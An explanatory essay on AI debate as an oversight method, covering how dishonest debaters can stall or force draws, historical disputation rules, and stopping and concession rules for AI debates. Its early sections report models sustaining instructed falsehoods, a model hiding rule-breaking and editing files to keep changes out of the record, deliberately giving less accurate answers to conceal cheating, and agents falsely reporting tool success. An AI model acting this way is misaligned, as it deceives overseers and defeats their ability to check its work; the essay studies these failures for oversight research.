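The rate at which OpenAI's o1 model kept up a falsehood depends heavily on the denominator. With the instruction in the system prompt, o1 deceived in 70.53% of cases at first. It deceived again in 91.12% of the follow-ups, and 75.36% of those second deceptions were consistent with the first. Multiplying these rates shows that o1 kept up a consistent falsehood on about 48% of the questions it could otherwise answer.

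Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 obeyed at first in 80% to 99% of cases, but deceived again in only 7% to 8%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet either refused or announced that it was lying. For example, it said that it would claim 314 + 527 was 731 and that this was incorrect.

In step 4, nobody showed the model that its first answer was wrong, so it could pass by remembering its own story. Alice, however, has to repeat hers after Bob has refuted it. The experiment therefore shows that some models in 2025 could sustain an assigned falsehood across a conversation, as a persistent denier must, but not how they would respond to a proof.

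### False claims that come from training

The same researchers also produced falsehoods without telling the model to lie when it answered. They trained models on 1,500 questions and answers, including 300 misleading ones that were all on one topic, such as geography. GPT-4o then gave deceptive answers 64.72% of the time on that topic and 2.98% of the time on others. It is less clear in this experiment that the model still had the correct information when it gave false answers. The original model could answer these questions, but training on false answers might have changed that information.

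Hollinsworth and colleagues' second kind of evidence can help with this doubt. They report that some widely used open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, lie about politically sensitive topics when under pressure. If such a model gives the true answer once the pressure is gone, it knew the answer all along. In November 2025 Anthropic published a study of models that state things they believe to be false. Of the remedies it tried, training on general examples against deception and prompts that encouraged honesty worked best. Neither remedy supplies missing facts, so they would be unlikely to work on a model that was merely ignorant.

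### What models report about their own actions

A debater may also deny something it did, such as making a claim earlier in the debate. The closest evidence comes from AI agents, models that carry out tasks with tools such as a file editor or a web browser.

Early versions of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview sometimes broke a rule and then hid it, according to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*. The article draws on the model's system card, Anthropic's report on its tests of the model. *Section 4a*, an independent summary of the card, puts such cover-ups at under 0.001% of interactions. In one, the model reasoned that its answer should not be "too accurate" because that might reveal it had cheated. In another, it edited files in a way that kept the changes out of the record. The final version appears to behave better.

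In these cases the model concealed what it did, but nobody had asked it and received a false denial, which would be closer to Alice's behaviour. OpenAI used a similarly broad category in tests with the evaluation group Apollo Research, counting any "deliberate withholding or distortion of task-relevant information" as a covert action. That definition can cover both silence and a lie in reply to a direct question, so the rate of covert actions doesn't show how often a model falsely denies something.

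An agent can also give a false account of its work without intending to deceive. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) examined agents whose tools had failed or whose data were missing. Many continued as if the tool had worked and filled in the missing information themselves. The study suggests this is probably because training rewards answers that look complete, and because the signs of failure are often weak enough for agents to treat them as small glitches. A clearer error message would test the second explanation. If an agent still reports success after reading one, weak signals cannot be the reason, and the report is a knowing falsehood under Hollinsworth and colleagues' definition.

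Confident guesses fall somewhere between error and deceit. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. Since being unsure of an answer is different from believing it false, such an answer is not a knowing falsehood, though a claim to be certain of it would be.

Asking the model is a poor way to settle any of this. Hollinsworth and colleagues studied two models that denied, in the same words, having a hidden goal. Only one had been given that goal in training, so only its denial was a lie, but a reader could not have told the two apart. A probe, which is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials. The judge in an ordinary debate has only the transcript and so cannot use such a probe. The researchers built this case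 on purpose, however, and they remark that models rarely deceive spontaneously.

### Giving up a correct answer

Models can also yield too easily. Prasad and Nguyen cite a 2023 study by Xu and colleagues in which models abandoned correct beliefs during persuasive conversations, and a 2025 study by Agarwal and Khanna in which long, confident arguments persuaded models to accept falsehoods. They also cite Wilie and colleagues (2024), who found that most models failed to revise their first conclusions when given contradictory information. These findings are compatible if confident wording influences models more than evidence does.

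One of the Gemini 2.5 complaints shows both failures in a single conversation. The model told a user that the date on a security camera picture was wrong. The user played along and eventually convinced it that he was sending information from the future. The model accepted time travel rather than give up its belief that the year was 2024.

Training a model not to give in to false claims may make it more stubborn when it is wrong, and training it to be less stubborn may make it give in more easily. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview covers both resistance to false premises and pressure to capitulate, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, another summary of the card. Mythos Preview did better than any earlier Claude model on nearly every measure of honesty in Anthropic's own tests. But Perplexity also appeared to be rejecting a false premise when it wrongly told users that nobody had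 captured Maduro. A test in which the user is always wrong would count that answer as correct, so testers have to include cases where the user is right if they want to tell firmness from stubbornness.

The persuasion studies and the Gemini complaint do not come from oversight debates. The models in Du and colleagues' experiments gave way rather easily, but they were cooperating. In an oversight debate, the reward for winning discourages giving way but may not remove the tendency. If Bob is a model that yields to confident repetition, Alice can insist that 9 is prime until he agrees, and she wins the point without having to fool the judge herself.

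## How older systems of disputation ended a debate with someone who would not yield

Lewis Carroll's Achilles could not end his argument with the Tortoise because he needed the Tortoise to accept the conclusion. If a debate can end only when both sides agree, the more stubborn side decides when it ends. Greek, Islamic, Indian and medieval European disputation all had ways to settle a debate without the loser's agreement, and twentieth-century logicians wrote more exact rules for doing so.

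### Greek question and answer

In ancient Greek dialectic, a questioner debated with an answerer, sometimes before an audience. The answerer took a position, and the questioner asked yes-or-no questions, hoping for answers that contradicted the position or reduced it to absurdity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical Supplement*, the answerer's only task was to remain unrefuted for a fixed time. A debate therefore ended when the answers amounted to a refutation or when time ran out.

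In *Topics*, Aristotle allows the answerer some fair ways to resist. An answerer can say "I do not understand" when a question could mean several things, and can reject a generalisation by giving a counterexample. Suppose Bob lists 4, 6, 8 and 10 and asks Alice to grant that no even number is prime. She can refuse by naming 2, which Aristotle mentions as the only even prime. Bob should then ask her to grant that no even number except 2 is prime. If she still refuses, he can demand another counterexample, and if she has none, he is entitled to her agreement.

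Aristotle calls an answerer ill-tempered for holding up the argument without a counterexample or a counter-argument. Even a counter-argument may not justify the delay. Zeno's argument that nothing can move was hard to refute, but Aristotle saw no reason to stop saying that things move.

Aristotle lists four ways to stop a questioner from reaching a conclusion, but only one identifies the error in the argument. Suppose someone argues that whoever sits is writing, that Socrates is sitting, and that Socrates is therefore writing. The answerer should reject the claim that whoever sits is writing. Denying that Socrates is sitting would not solve the problem, even if he were standing, because the same bad argument could be made about anyone who is sitting. The other three ways only hinder the questioner. The worst is to raise objections that would take longer to answer than the time left.

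Aristotle also advises the questioner to finish by stating the conclusion as something that follows, rather than asking the answerer to agree to it. If the questioner asks and the answerer shakes his head, the argument seems to have failed. In Aristotle's view, an answerer who denies what follows from his own answers has already lost, but onlookers who cannot follow the reasoning may not realise it. For a similar reason, he advises against arguing that a position leads to something impossible unless the impossibility is obvious, because people will deny that it is impossible.

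Aristotle says that if the answerer will not answer at all, the questioner should rebuke him or break off the discussion, and is at fault if he just keeps asking. He compares such an answerer to a bad partner who hinders shared work. He adds that people should then criticise the speaker and not the argument, since neither side can complete a discussion properly alone.

These rules make it clear who has lost, but they depend on the audience noticing. A stubborn answerer could hold out in front of a confused audience until time ran out and appear to have won.

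### Silence and compulsion in munazara

Munazara is the art of disputation between a claimant and a questioner that Taşköprüzade's handbook teaches. Besides challenging a premise or the whole proof, the questioner may argue for the opposite conclusion. The handbook, which Arif translates, recognises two endings:

- *Ifham* (silencing) happens when the claimant cannot produce any more arguments for the thesis and falls silent.
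- *Ilzam* (compulsion) happens when the questioner cannot raise any more objections, because the claimant's argument has reached a proposition that is necessarily true or that the questioner accepts.

Taşköprüzade's reason for thinking that one of these must happen is that neither side can go on performing its task for ever.

In the description of the second ending, Arif's English has "widely accepted" where the Arabic printed beside it means "accepted by the questioner". Under the Arabic wording, a claimant can win from something the questioner has granted, but not by appealing to popular opinion. Arif's commentary also describes *ilzam* as forcing the questioner to concede, but under the handbook's own definition, the questioner only has to run out of objections.

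A questioner could prolong a debate indefinitely by simply saying "no". Under the handbook's rules, rejecting a whole proof without support is mukabara and is "not heard", a literal translation of the Arabic. The claimant does not have to answer it, and it does not keep the debate open. If the questioner instead challenges a premise that is evident or that she has already conceded, the claimant only needs to remind her that it is evident or that she conceded it.

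The rules also cover claimants who insist on a claim without supporting it. *Sequencing Critical Moves for Ethical Argumentation Practice* (Oruç, Üzelgün and Sadek, 2023) describes this as a separate fault called *tahakkum*, or subjugation. The paper also explains why some disputes were harder to close. Munazara scholars distinguished necessary arguments, which go back to an indisputable starting point such as something people can see, from "presumable" ones, which often do not. They disagreed about whether two opposing presumable arguments could both be sound. If they could, running out of objections would not show that a questioner's own view was wrong.

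Silence can also be misleading. Ibn Haldun University's *Introduction to Munazara* mentions that a debater may stay silent in the hope that the other person will notice an error without help. A spectator might mistake this courtesy for *ifham*.

### Twenty-two ways to lose in Nyaya

Nyaya, a classical Indian school of philosophy, listed the mistakes that lose a debate. Its main text, the *Nyaya-sutra*, was widely available by about 150 CE and distinguishes honest debate, in which both sides look for the truth, from two competitive kinds, in which they want to win. One debater proposes a thesis and gives a reason for it, and the other attacks it. In one of the competitive kinds, the attacker does not have to defend a thesis of his own.

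Such a mistake is a *nigrahasthana*, literally a "ground of defeat". Chateerjee, in *Nyaya Theory of Knowledge*, traces these grounds to misunderstanding or to a lack of understanding. The sutra that names all 22, which Srinivasan quotes in a post on a question-and-answer site, includes the following:

- giving up, changing or contradicting one's own thesis
- replacing one's reason with a different one
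- talking nonsense or changing the subject
- repeating oneself
- having no reply, or making an excuse to leave
- missing a fault in the opponent's argument, or alleging one that is not there.

A stubborn debater would find it hard to avoid all 22 grounds for defeat, though none of them is simply stubbornness. If Alice repeats that 9 is prime, she loses for repetition. If she says nothing, she loses for having no reply. If she denies having said that 9 is prime, she loses for giving up her thesis. She also loses if she fails to take up a point that Bob has stated three times and the audience has understood.

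The audience therefore decides some of what Aristotle left to chance. *Philosophy of Charaka-samhita* (Asokan, 2008) reports a similar rule in an early Indian medical text, under which a debater loses when an assembly of learned people cannot understand his argument. His opponent could not win just by claiming not to understand it.

Nyaya writers also studied deadlock, using an example with six rounds. In the opening, as given in Shah's *Indian Logic Part 03*, one debater argues that a word is not eternal because a speaker's effort produces it. The other replies that the effort may only reveal a word that already existed. The first debater could rightly answer that effort can reveal only what was hidden, and nothing hides a word. Instead, he complains that the objection is just as faulty as his own argument. The second debater says the same of the complaint, and they trade charges until the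 sixth round, with neither thesis proved. Neither debater denies an evident fact, but both have stopped addressing the point in dispute.

The Buddhist philosopher Dharmakirti reduced the list of 22 grounds for defeat to two, one for each side. The proponent loses by saying something that does not contribute to the proof, and the opponent loses by failing to point out a real defect. The Nyaya philosopher Jayanta replied that the 22 grounds were only meant as examples. Dharmakirti's version is easier to remember, but whoever applies it must decide what counts as contributing to the proof.

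### Medieval obligationes

In the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries, logic students at European universities took part in disputations called *obligationes*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Medieval Theories of Obligationes*, the respondent accepted a duty at the start and had to answer consistently with it. These disputations were not meant to find out whether anything was true.

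In the best-known kind, the opponent begins by positing a statement, usually a false one. If the respondent admits it, he must treat it as true until the exercise ends. The opponent then proposes other statements one at a time, and the respondent must concede, deny or doubt each one. Walter Burley's rules, which seem to have been the standard ones, work like this:

1. The respondent concedes a statement if it follows from the posited statement, together with everything he has conceded so far and the opposite of everything he has denied.
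2. He denies a statement if its opposite follows from them.
3. If neither follows, he answers from what he knows, and says "I doubt it" if he does not know.

The encyclopedia gives a modern example. The opponent posits that Atlanta is the capital of Pennsylvania. He then proposes that Atlanta is south of the Mason-Dixon Line, the traditional boundary between the northern and southern United States. The respondent knows this is true and concedes it. The opponent next proposes that the capital of Pennsylvania is south of the line. This is false, but it follows from what the respondent has already accepted, so he must concede it too.

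The exercise ends when the opponent says *cedat tempus*, "time is up". Uckelman quotes the philosopher William of Ockham's explanation that people see only then whether the respondent has answered well. The opponent can also use these words to pause the exercise and point out a mistake. In the version that *Paul of Venice on Obligations* describes, the respondent fails and the exchange ends as soon as he breaks the rules or grants something inconsistent with the statement he agreed to uphold. In either version, a respondent who accepts two premises and denies what follows from them has given a wrong answer, and the opponent does not have to persuade him of that.

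Another logician, Roger Swyneshed, wanted the respondent to consider only what followed from the posited statement, not his earlier answers. His rules are easier to follow, but a respondent can answer correctly each time and still accept statements that cannot all be true. Suppose a man sitting in Oxford admits the posited statement that he is in Rome or running. He must concede this statement when the opponent proposes it. He must also concede that he is not in Rome and that he is not running, because he knows that both are true. The rules therefore have to specify which earlier answers still bind a speaker before anyone can call a refusal inconsistent.

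### Modern rules

In *Fallacies* (1970), the Australian philosopher Charles Hamblin described dialogue systems in which each speaker has a commitment store, a public list of the statements that speaker has made or accepted. Asserting a statement adds it to the list, and withdrawing it removes it. In one of his systems, a statement also goes into the listener's store unless the listener rejects it or declines to commit to it in the next turn, so a debater cannot avoid commitment by ignoring a point.

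In Hamblin's system, a speaker's commitment store records the statements she has granted, whether or not she believes them. The store does not end the debate, and it need not include everything that follows from those statements. If Alice has accepted two premises, someone still has to show that the conclusion follows.

Pragma-dialectics, Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst's theory of how people should resolve a difference of opinion by argument, includes rules for ending the discussion. Oruç and colleagues note that it also treats arguments as statements that create public commitments, not as private thoughts. Under its closing rule, a party who fails to defend a standpoint must withdraw it, and if a party defends one conclusively, the other must withdraw their doubts. Whether a defence is conclusive depends on the starting points and tests that both agreed on earlier. The full procedure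 also bars a party from making the same move twice for the same purpose.

The closing rule still depends on the loser's cooperation. A loser who refuses breaks the rule, and anyone watching can point this out, but the theory provides no judge to end the discussion. It is weaker here than Taşköprüzade's older handbook, which lets the claimant ignore the refusal.

Dialogical logic, which Paul Lorenzen and Kuno Lorenz developed from the late 1950s, can end a debate without the loser's cooperation. It treats a proof as a game between a Proponent, who defends a thesis, and an Opponent, who attacks it. A player with no permitted move left loses. Suppose the Opponent has granted "P" and "if P, then Q". The Proponent attacks the second statement by asserting P, which he may do because the Opponent has already granted it. The Opponent must now assert Q. She cannot challenge a simple statement such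 as P, so if she will not assert Q and has no other move, she loses. The Tortoise could not ask for another premise in this game, because no rule allows it.

A player could still try to avoid losing by repeating the same attack. Later versions prevent this with a repetition rank, a number that each player chooses at the start. It limits how many times the player may attack any one statement or defend against an attack on it. Because the ranks are finite, every exchange ends after a finite number of moves, even if neither player wants to stop. The exchange can still be long, because a high rank allows a lot of repetition.

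### The same refusal in two systems

To see how much the rules change the result, take one short exchange:

1. Alice grants that a product of two smaller whole numbers is not prime.
2. She grants that 9 is 3 times 3.
3. Bob concludes that 9 is not prime. Alice answers that it is, and gives no reason.

In Greek dialectic, Alice is the answerer, defending the claim that 9 is prime. She has lost because her own answers contradict it. But if Bob asks "So 9 is not prime, is it?" and she says "It is prime", some of the audience may think his argument failed, and he has to spend time explaining why it didn't. If he keeps asking, he counts as a bad questioner. Bob should instead state the conclusion himself, point to her two answers and stop.

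Suppose Bob is the claimant in a munazara and his thesis is that 9 is not prime. Alice can't ask him to prove either premise, because she has conceded both. She could reject the proof as a whole, but she would have to support that objection, and a bare "no" doesn't count. She also has no argument for the opposite conclusion. Since she has no other objection, the debate ends in *ilzam*, and Bob does not have to say anything more.

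Alice loses in both systems, but her refusal harms Bob more in the Greek one, where it can confuse the audience and use up time. In munazara, it has no effect on the result.

Nobody needs to know what Alice believes in either case, and she may still be certain that 9 is prime after she loses. In all of these systems, defeat depends on the moves the debaters have made in public. Somebody still has to recognise that the conclusion follows from what she granted. Aristotle worried about onlookers who could not do this, and the Indian texts relied on learned assemblies.

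### Losing an argument and being right

If the moves made in a debate decide who loses, the more skilled debater may win with the worse case. Adeimantus raises this objection in Book VI of Plato's *Republic*. He says that people who debate with Socrates feel each question lead them a little further astray, until the small errors add up to a great defeat, like weak draughts players who end up with no piece to move. Benjamin Jowett's paraphrase in his *Introduction and Analysis* adds that the beaten man "may be right" all along.

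Some teachers of debate encouraged this kind of victory. Prets (2000) quotes an early Indian passage that advises debaters to take on only equal or weaker opponents and to avoid a hostile jury. It also recommends overwhelming an unlearned opponent with long quotations and using difficult words against one who is weak in theory. An opponent faced with these tactics might well be unable to reply, which is one of the 22 grounds of defeat.

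According to the *Nyaya-sutra*, hard competitive debate protects the truth as thorns protect seedlings (quoted in Prets 2003). This may justify a philosopher who uses tricks against a sophist, but a sophist can use the same tricks to protect a falsehood.

Even a respondent who makes no mistakes can be forced to concede something absurd. Under Burley's rules, the opponent can begin with any false but possible statement and lead the respondent to concede any other statement consistent with it. Suppose the opponent again posits that Atlanta is the capital of Pennsylvania. He then proposes "Atlanta is not the capital of Pennsylvania, or the Moon is made of cheese". The respondent knows that the first half is true, so he must concede the whole. But he has agreed to treat the first half as false, so he must then concede that the Moon is made of cheese. This does no harm in a logic exercise, because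 nobody takes the concession as evidence about the Moon.

In a debate about what is true, the conclusion to draw from a defeat depends on how it happened. Aristotle notes that a debater may be refuted either for choosing a bad position or for defending a position badly. The two endings in munazara also support different conclusions. *Ifham* shows that the claimant failed to prove the thesis, which may still be true. *Ilzam* supports the thesis strongly when the argument ends in something evident, but much less when it ends in something the questioner merely accepted.

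Suppose Bob claims that 51 is prime. He argues that a number of that size is prime if 2, 3, 5 and 7 do not divide it. Alice checks 2, 5 and 7, carelessly grants that 3 does not divide 51, and has no further objection. Bob wins by *ilzam*, although 51 is 3 times 17. Alice can correct her mistake later only if the rules let her take back what she granted.

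## Rules for when an AI debate stops

The stopping rule is the condition that ends an AI debate, and developers have to write it before the debate begins. A persistent denier such as Alice can test the rule by using up the judge's time and by leaving the disputed point as unclear as it was when she first denied it.

### A fixed number of turns

The simplest rule, used in the formal 2018 game, is to limit the number of statements. If Alice and Bob get five statements each, the judge reads at most ten, whatever Alice does.

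The limit does not make Alice answer Bob's points. Suppose Bob points out in his second statement that 9 is 3 times 3, and Alice denies it in every statement she has left. Bob can repeat the multiplication each time, or move on and risk the judge thinking he has dropped the point. Either way, the debate ends on time with the two sides no closer to agreement.

If Alice speaks last, Bob cannot reply to her final denial or to any new false claim she saves for that turn. A low word limit also favours her, because "9 is prime" takes three words and a refutation usually takes more. But a limit high enough for a difficult proof gives her a lot of room to repeat herself when the proof is easy.

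### Letting the judge end it

In Michael and colleagues' experiments, the judge decided when to stop. After each round, the judge gave a probability for each of the two answers, then either ended the debate or paid a small penalty for another round. The judge's score was:

S = log₂(p) − 0.05t

Here p is the probability the judge finally gave to the correct answer, and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who immediately gives the correct answer 100% scores 0, and one who immediately gives it 50% scores −1.

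A judge can use the formula to decide whether to hold another round. A judge who is 80% sure, and is right to be 80% sure, can expect a score of about −0.72 by stopping now. Another round is worthwhile only if the judge expects it to improve that score by more than 0.05. Above about 99.4% certainty, even a round that would settle the question completely isn't worthwhile. If Alice is only repeating herself, the judge will learn nothing from the next round and should stop. This improves on a fixed limit because the judge doesn't have to sit through the rest of her turns.

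The length penalty applies only to the judge, however. A debater's score was the logarithm of the probability that the judge gave to her answer, regardless of the debate's length. Michael and colleagues deliberately left out a length penalty for debaters, because one who expected to lose might argue badly to end the debate sooner. That seems sensible, but it means Alice loses no points for repeating herself. If one more denial raises the judge's probability for her answer from 2% to 3%, her score rises by almost 0.6, while the extra round lowers the judge's score by 0.05.

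Debates between people lasted 2.7 rounds on average. When GPT-4 played both debaters, debates lasted 3.8 rounds, and 35% of the text the debaters quoted from the story repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for people. The average judge of an AI debate would have scored better by saying 50% at the start and stopping. The repetition was probably due more to lack of skill than to stubbornness, and GPT-4 is now an old model. But repetitive debaters wasted the judges' time even though the judges could stop whenever they liked.

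Judges also stopped too early. Of the debates between people that judges got wrong, 25% ended after one round, and 8% ended as soon as the judge had switched sides, so nobody could answer the judge's new reasoning. Michael and colleagues suggest making judges wait at least one more round in both situations. The extra round would let Alice deny again that 9 is 3 times 3, but that drawback is small compared with the benefit of letting Bob answer her.

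### Why free-form debates failed

A judge who can stop a debate at any time still needs the debaters to reach a point worth stopping at. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup* (2020), describe how hard this was in debates they ran at OpenAI in the second half of 2019. People played both debaters, one arguing honestly for the right answer to a physics puzzle and the other defending a worse answer. One puzzle asked whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The researchers wanted judges to choose correctly more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

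In the early debates, the two sides took turns to write short passages of free text. These debates did not work reliably, even with clever and motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on the task. The dishonest debater had several ways to avoid being pinned down:

- They ignored questions, and the judge lost track of which ones they had answered.
- They pretended not to understand a question, or complained that it was too vague.
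- They asked a new question to change the subject.
- They broke the problem down in a misleading way and then made claims that were each true.

In one debate, the honest side asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice had frozen unevenly, so that its density varied. Barnes and colleagues say the dishonest side played for time by asking what "the density varying" meant and adding a question of its own. In many of the debates, both sides ended up repeating slightly different versions of their best argument.

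This kind of evasion is harder to deal with than Alice's denial. The judge can check her false claim that 9 is prime, but a debater who asks for a clearer question has said nothing false, and honest debaters sometimes need to ask for one too. Barnes and colleagues do not report how often each tactic worked, so their account is better evidence that these failures happen than of how common they are.

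### Narrowing to a depth limit

Their solution was to make the debaters narrow the argument. The rules work like this:

1. One debater defends a claim and the other defends an objection to it. At the same time, each writes an argument made up of two to four smaller claims, in no more than 250 characters.
2. Each then lists objections to the other's argument, again at the same time and within 250 characters.
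3. Each debater concedes or challenges every objection to their own argument.
4. If a debater has challenged an objection, it becomes the subject of a new round. If there are several, the debate continues on only one of them. Each new round lowers the depth limit by one.
5. When the depth limit reaches zero, or no challenged objection is left, the judge decides who won the final round. The winner of that round wins the whole debate.

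Neither side gets the last word because both write at the same time. The rules do not specify who chooses the objection in step 4. Barnes and colleagues let the dishonest debater choose, to make their tests harder. Developers could not do this in training because they do not know which debater is dishonest.

Barnes and colleagues illustrate the rules with the count of primes up to 20:

| Round | Alice's claim | Bob's objection |
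|---|---|---|
| 1 | There are 9 primes up to 20 | There are 8 |
| 2 | There are 5 primes up to 10 | There are 4 |
| 3 | There are 2 primes between 5 and 10 | There is only 1 |

In round 1, Alice can support her total by claiming five primes up to 10 and four from 11 to 20. Bob accepts the four, which are 11, 13, 17 and 19, but objects to the five. Alice challenges his objection, and round 2 is about the numbers up to 10. She claims three primes up to 5, which is correct, and two from 6 to 10. Bob objects that 7 is the only prime from 6 to 10.

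The word "between" could be read in two ways here. If it includes 5, there are two primes, 5 and 7, but then Alice has counted 5 twice. Bob can make her commit to one meaning through cross-examination, in which he questions a separate copy of her.

In the published example, the judge decides the debate at this point and only has to check the numbers from 6 to 10. Two more rounds would take Alice and Bob down to a single number. Alice would have to claim that there is a prime from 8 to 10, and finally that 9 is prime.

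Under these rules, each time Alice challenges an objection to her count, she has to defend a smaller claim with one fewer round left, so her denials no longer stall the debate as they did in the free-form version.

The saving is much greater in a long argument. Suppose Alice presents a calculation with 1,024 steps, one of which is wrong. She states the result after step 512, Bob objects to the half that contains the mistake, and they repeat the process on that half. Each round halves the number of steps left, so one step is left after ten rounds, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. If Alice divided the calculation into four parts each time, five rounds would be enough. A calculation of about a million steps would take 20 rounds of halving.

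The depth limit therefore has to suit both the length of the argument and the judge's ability. With a limit of six rounds of halving, Alice and Bob would still have 16 steps in dispute. A judge who can check 16 steps could still decide the debate, but one who can check only one would have to guess.

### Forcing a draw

Barnes and colleagues worried that a dishonest debater might delay the debate, confuse everyone or otherwise force a draw. People can't make copies of themselves for cross-examination, so one version of the rules had them go back to an earlier round and replay the debate whenever an answer surprised the questioner. A losing debater could use this rule to delay the debate by repeatedly sending it back. The researchers relied on the debaters' good faith to prevent this, but would not expect the same from a model.

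Narrowing can also fail if Bob doesn't know which part of the argument is wrong. Barnes played both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. She was confident that, without friction, the water had to squirt equally far from both, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. Arguing the dishonest side, she used Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, to claim that water would squirt farther from one pipe. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this argument was wrong but couldn't find the mistake.

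*Debate update*, a follow-up from December 2020, gives a purer example using RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two secret primes. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factors smaller than itself. They pick a number X and argue that there is no factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but not which. Anyone who could reliably tell would be able to factor RSA-2048. The dishonest debater can likewise claim to know that the honest side's argument contains a mistake, but not where.

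Obfuscated arguments are long arguments with a flaw that neither debater can locate. If a 1,024-step calculation contained one mistake and Bob had to guess which half it was in, then which half of that half, and so on down to a single step, he would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of guessing correctly all ten times. The debate would still end after ten guesses, but probably on a correct step.

Alice cannot force this kind of draw by denying that 9 is 3 times 3, because Bob knows exactly where she is wrong. She would do better to defend her count with an argument that neither of them could follow.

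### Stopping when the models agree

Other stopping rules come from cooperative multi-agent debate, in which models discuss a question to reach a shared answer. One common rule, consensus stopping, ends the discussion once all the models agree.

*From Debate to Decision* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested stopping a debate when the models agree, using three models that answered multiple-choice questions in eight subjects over up to four rounds. When the models agreed, they took 1.36 to 1.81 rounds on average, depending on the subject. Among the discussions that stopped before the final round, the agreed answer was right 94.9% of the time in mathematics but only 67.9% of the time in law.

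In these discussions, the three models disagreed at first on 1,963 questions, and on 469 of them (23.9%) they all ended up agreeing on a wrong answer. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the models reinforcing one another's opinions. They did not test what happens when one model never changes its answer, but the effect is easy to predict from the rule. The discussion will run to the last round unless the other models switch to that model's answer, in which case that answer wins.

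In oversight debate, Alice loses if she agrees with Bob, so the rule is likely to end the debate early only if Bob concedes. In that case, the judge receives a wrong answer that both debaters endorse.

### A statistical test for agreement

Morandi (2026), in *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, also works with cooperating models, but does not wait for them all to agree. After each round, a separate model gives a score s between 0 and 1 for how closely their positions match. A test devised by the statistician Abraham Wald then compares two hypotheses, that the models have converged and that they have not. It keeps a running total:

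Λ = Σ log[f₁(s) / f₀(s)]

Here f₁(s) is how likely the score would be if the models had converged, and f₀(s) is how likely it would be if they had not. Morandi estimates both from earlier discussions. The discussion stops with "consensus" if Λ reaches an upper boundary A, and with "no consensus" if it falls to a lower boundary B:

- A = log((1 − β)/α)
- B = log(β/(1 − α))

α is the accepted risk of declaring consensus when there is none, and β is the risk of the opposite mistake. If both are 5%, A is log(0.95/0.05), the natural logarithm of 19, which is about 2.94. B is about −2.94. If the total is still between the boundaries after eight rounds, the discussion stops anyway and the system labels the result "capped".

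Unlike consensus stopping, this test can end a discussion because the models are making no progress. With the values in Morandi's worked example, one round of flat disagreement, scored at 0.20, lowers the total by 3.93, which is enough to end the discussion. If a denier kept the score at 0.4, each round would lower the total by about 1.3, and the discussion would stop after three rounds. But at a score of 0.5, each round lowers the total by only 0.23, and the discussion runs to the cap. A debater who seems to half agree can therefore keep the discussion going longer than one who denies everything.

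The test did well on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Discussions stopped after 1.01 rounds on average and reached 97.0% accuracy, compared with 99.0% for a fixed five rounds, which needed almost four times as many calls to the models. On MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, 99.5% of discussions ran to the maximum number of rounds. The scores there were much the same whether the models had agreed on a right answer or a wrong one, so they were no use for deciding when to stop. An overseer who wants to know whether 9 is prime needs a measure of truth, but Morandi's scoring model measures agreement.

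### Detecting a deadlock

A debate is deadlocked when both sides repeat their positions and add nothing new. *HCP-MAD* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) detects this with two counters. Two different models answer a question and, if they disagree, criticise each other's reasoning and answer again. The first counter goes up by one if neither model changes its answer and returns to zero if either does. The second counts rounds in which the models swap answers. When either counter reaches two, the discussion stops and more models vote on the answer. Some of them work from scratch, while others read a summary of the discussion first.

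If Alice and Bob were cooperating, this rule would end their debate quickly. She says 9 and he says 8, they repeat these answers for two rounds, and the vote begins. Alice cannot prevent the vote by refusing to concede.

The rule would need to change for oversight debate, because it compares only the answers. Bob also says 8 every time, as he should, so the counter would reach two even if he had just found a decisive argument. The developer would have to count rounds without a new reason instead. That is harder to measure, because a debater can reword the same reason, as the debaters in the physics experiments often did.

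### The verdict when nobody yields

A stopping rule limits how long a debate lasts but does not determine who wins. If the judge can check the final claim, as with "9 is prime", the judge can decide on the evidence. Otherwise, the developer needs a default verdict for unresolved debates, and each of the obvious choices has a weakness that Alice can exploit.

A draw rewards delay, even though it looks fair. Suppose a win is worth 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0, and Alice would normally win 2% of the time. If she can force a draw in one debate out of ten, her average reward more than triples, from 0.02 to 0.068.

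The developer could instead let an argument stand unless the opponent finds a flaw in it. Barnes and colleagues made this assumption but recognised that a dishonest debater could exploit it with an argument too large for anyone to check. The opposite rule, under which a claim fails unless its defender convinces the judge, would help Alice whenever Bob defends a true claim and she only has to deny it.

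The last option is to pass unresolved cases to someone else. Liu and colleagues put them to a vote among more models. Wang and colleagues use the models' combined probabilities to determine which answers remain plausible, and a person decides unless exactly one is left. In the final round, this would have sent a person 81.9% of the cases in which all the models agreed on a wrong answer, but also 31.9% of those in which they agreed on the right one. On law questions, the system settled only 6.2% without help. Escalation may well be the safest default, but it makes extra work for people, and a debater that can cause a deadlock at will can control how much.

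## Rules for conceding a point and being held to it

A deadlocked debate needs a default verdict, and Alice can exploit any default the developer chooses. A concession avoids this problem because the judge doesn't have to settle a point that both sides accept. In oversight debate, a debater concedes by accepting an opponent's claim or objection on the record, and the concession binds the debater from then on. If Alice admits in her second statement that 3 times 3 is 9, she can't deny it in her fourth.

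A losing debater has little reason to admit anything, so the developer has to decide which words or silences count as conceding and make conceding worthwhile for a debater who is wrong.

### What counts as conceding

A debater concedes a point most clearly by saying so, as in "you are right, 9 is not prime". Bob would gain more if Alice accepted his objection that there are only four primes up to 10, because she could not then replace 9 with another number. The narrowing procedure makes each debater concede or challenge every objection, so the transcript records both debaters' positions on each one.

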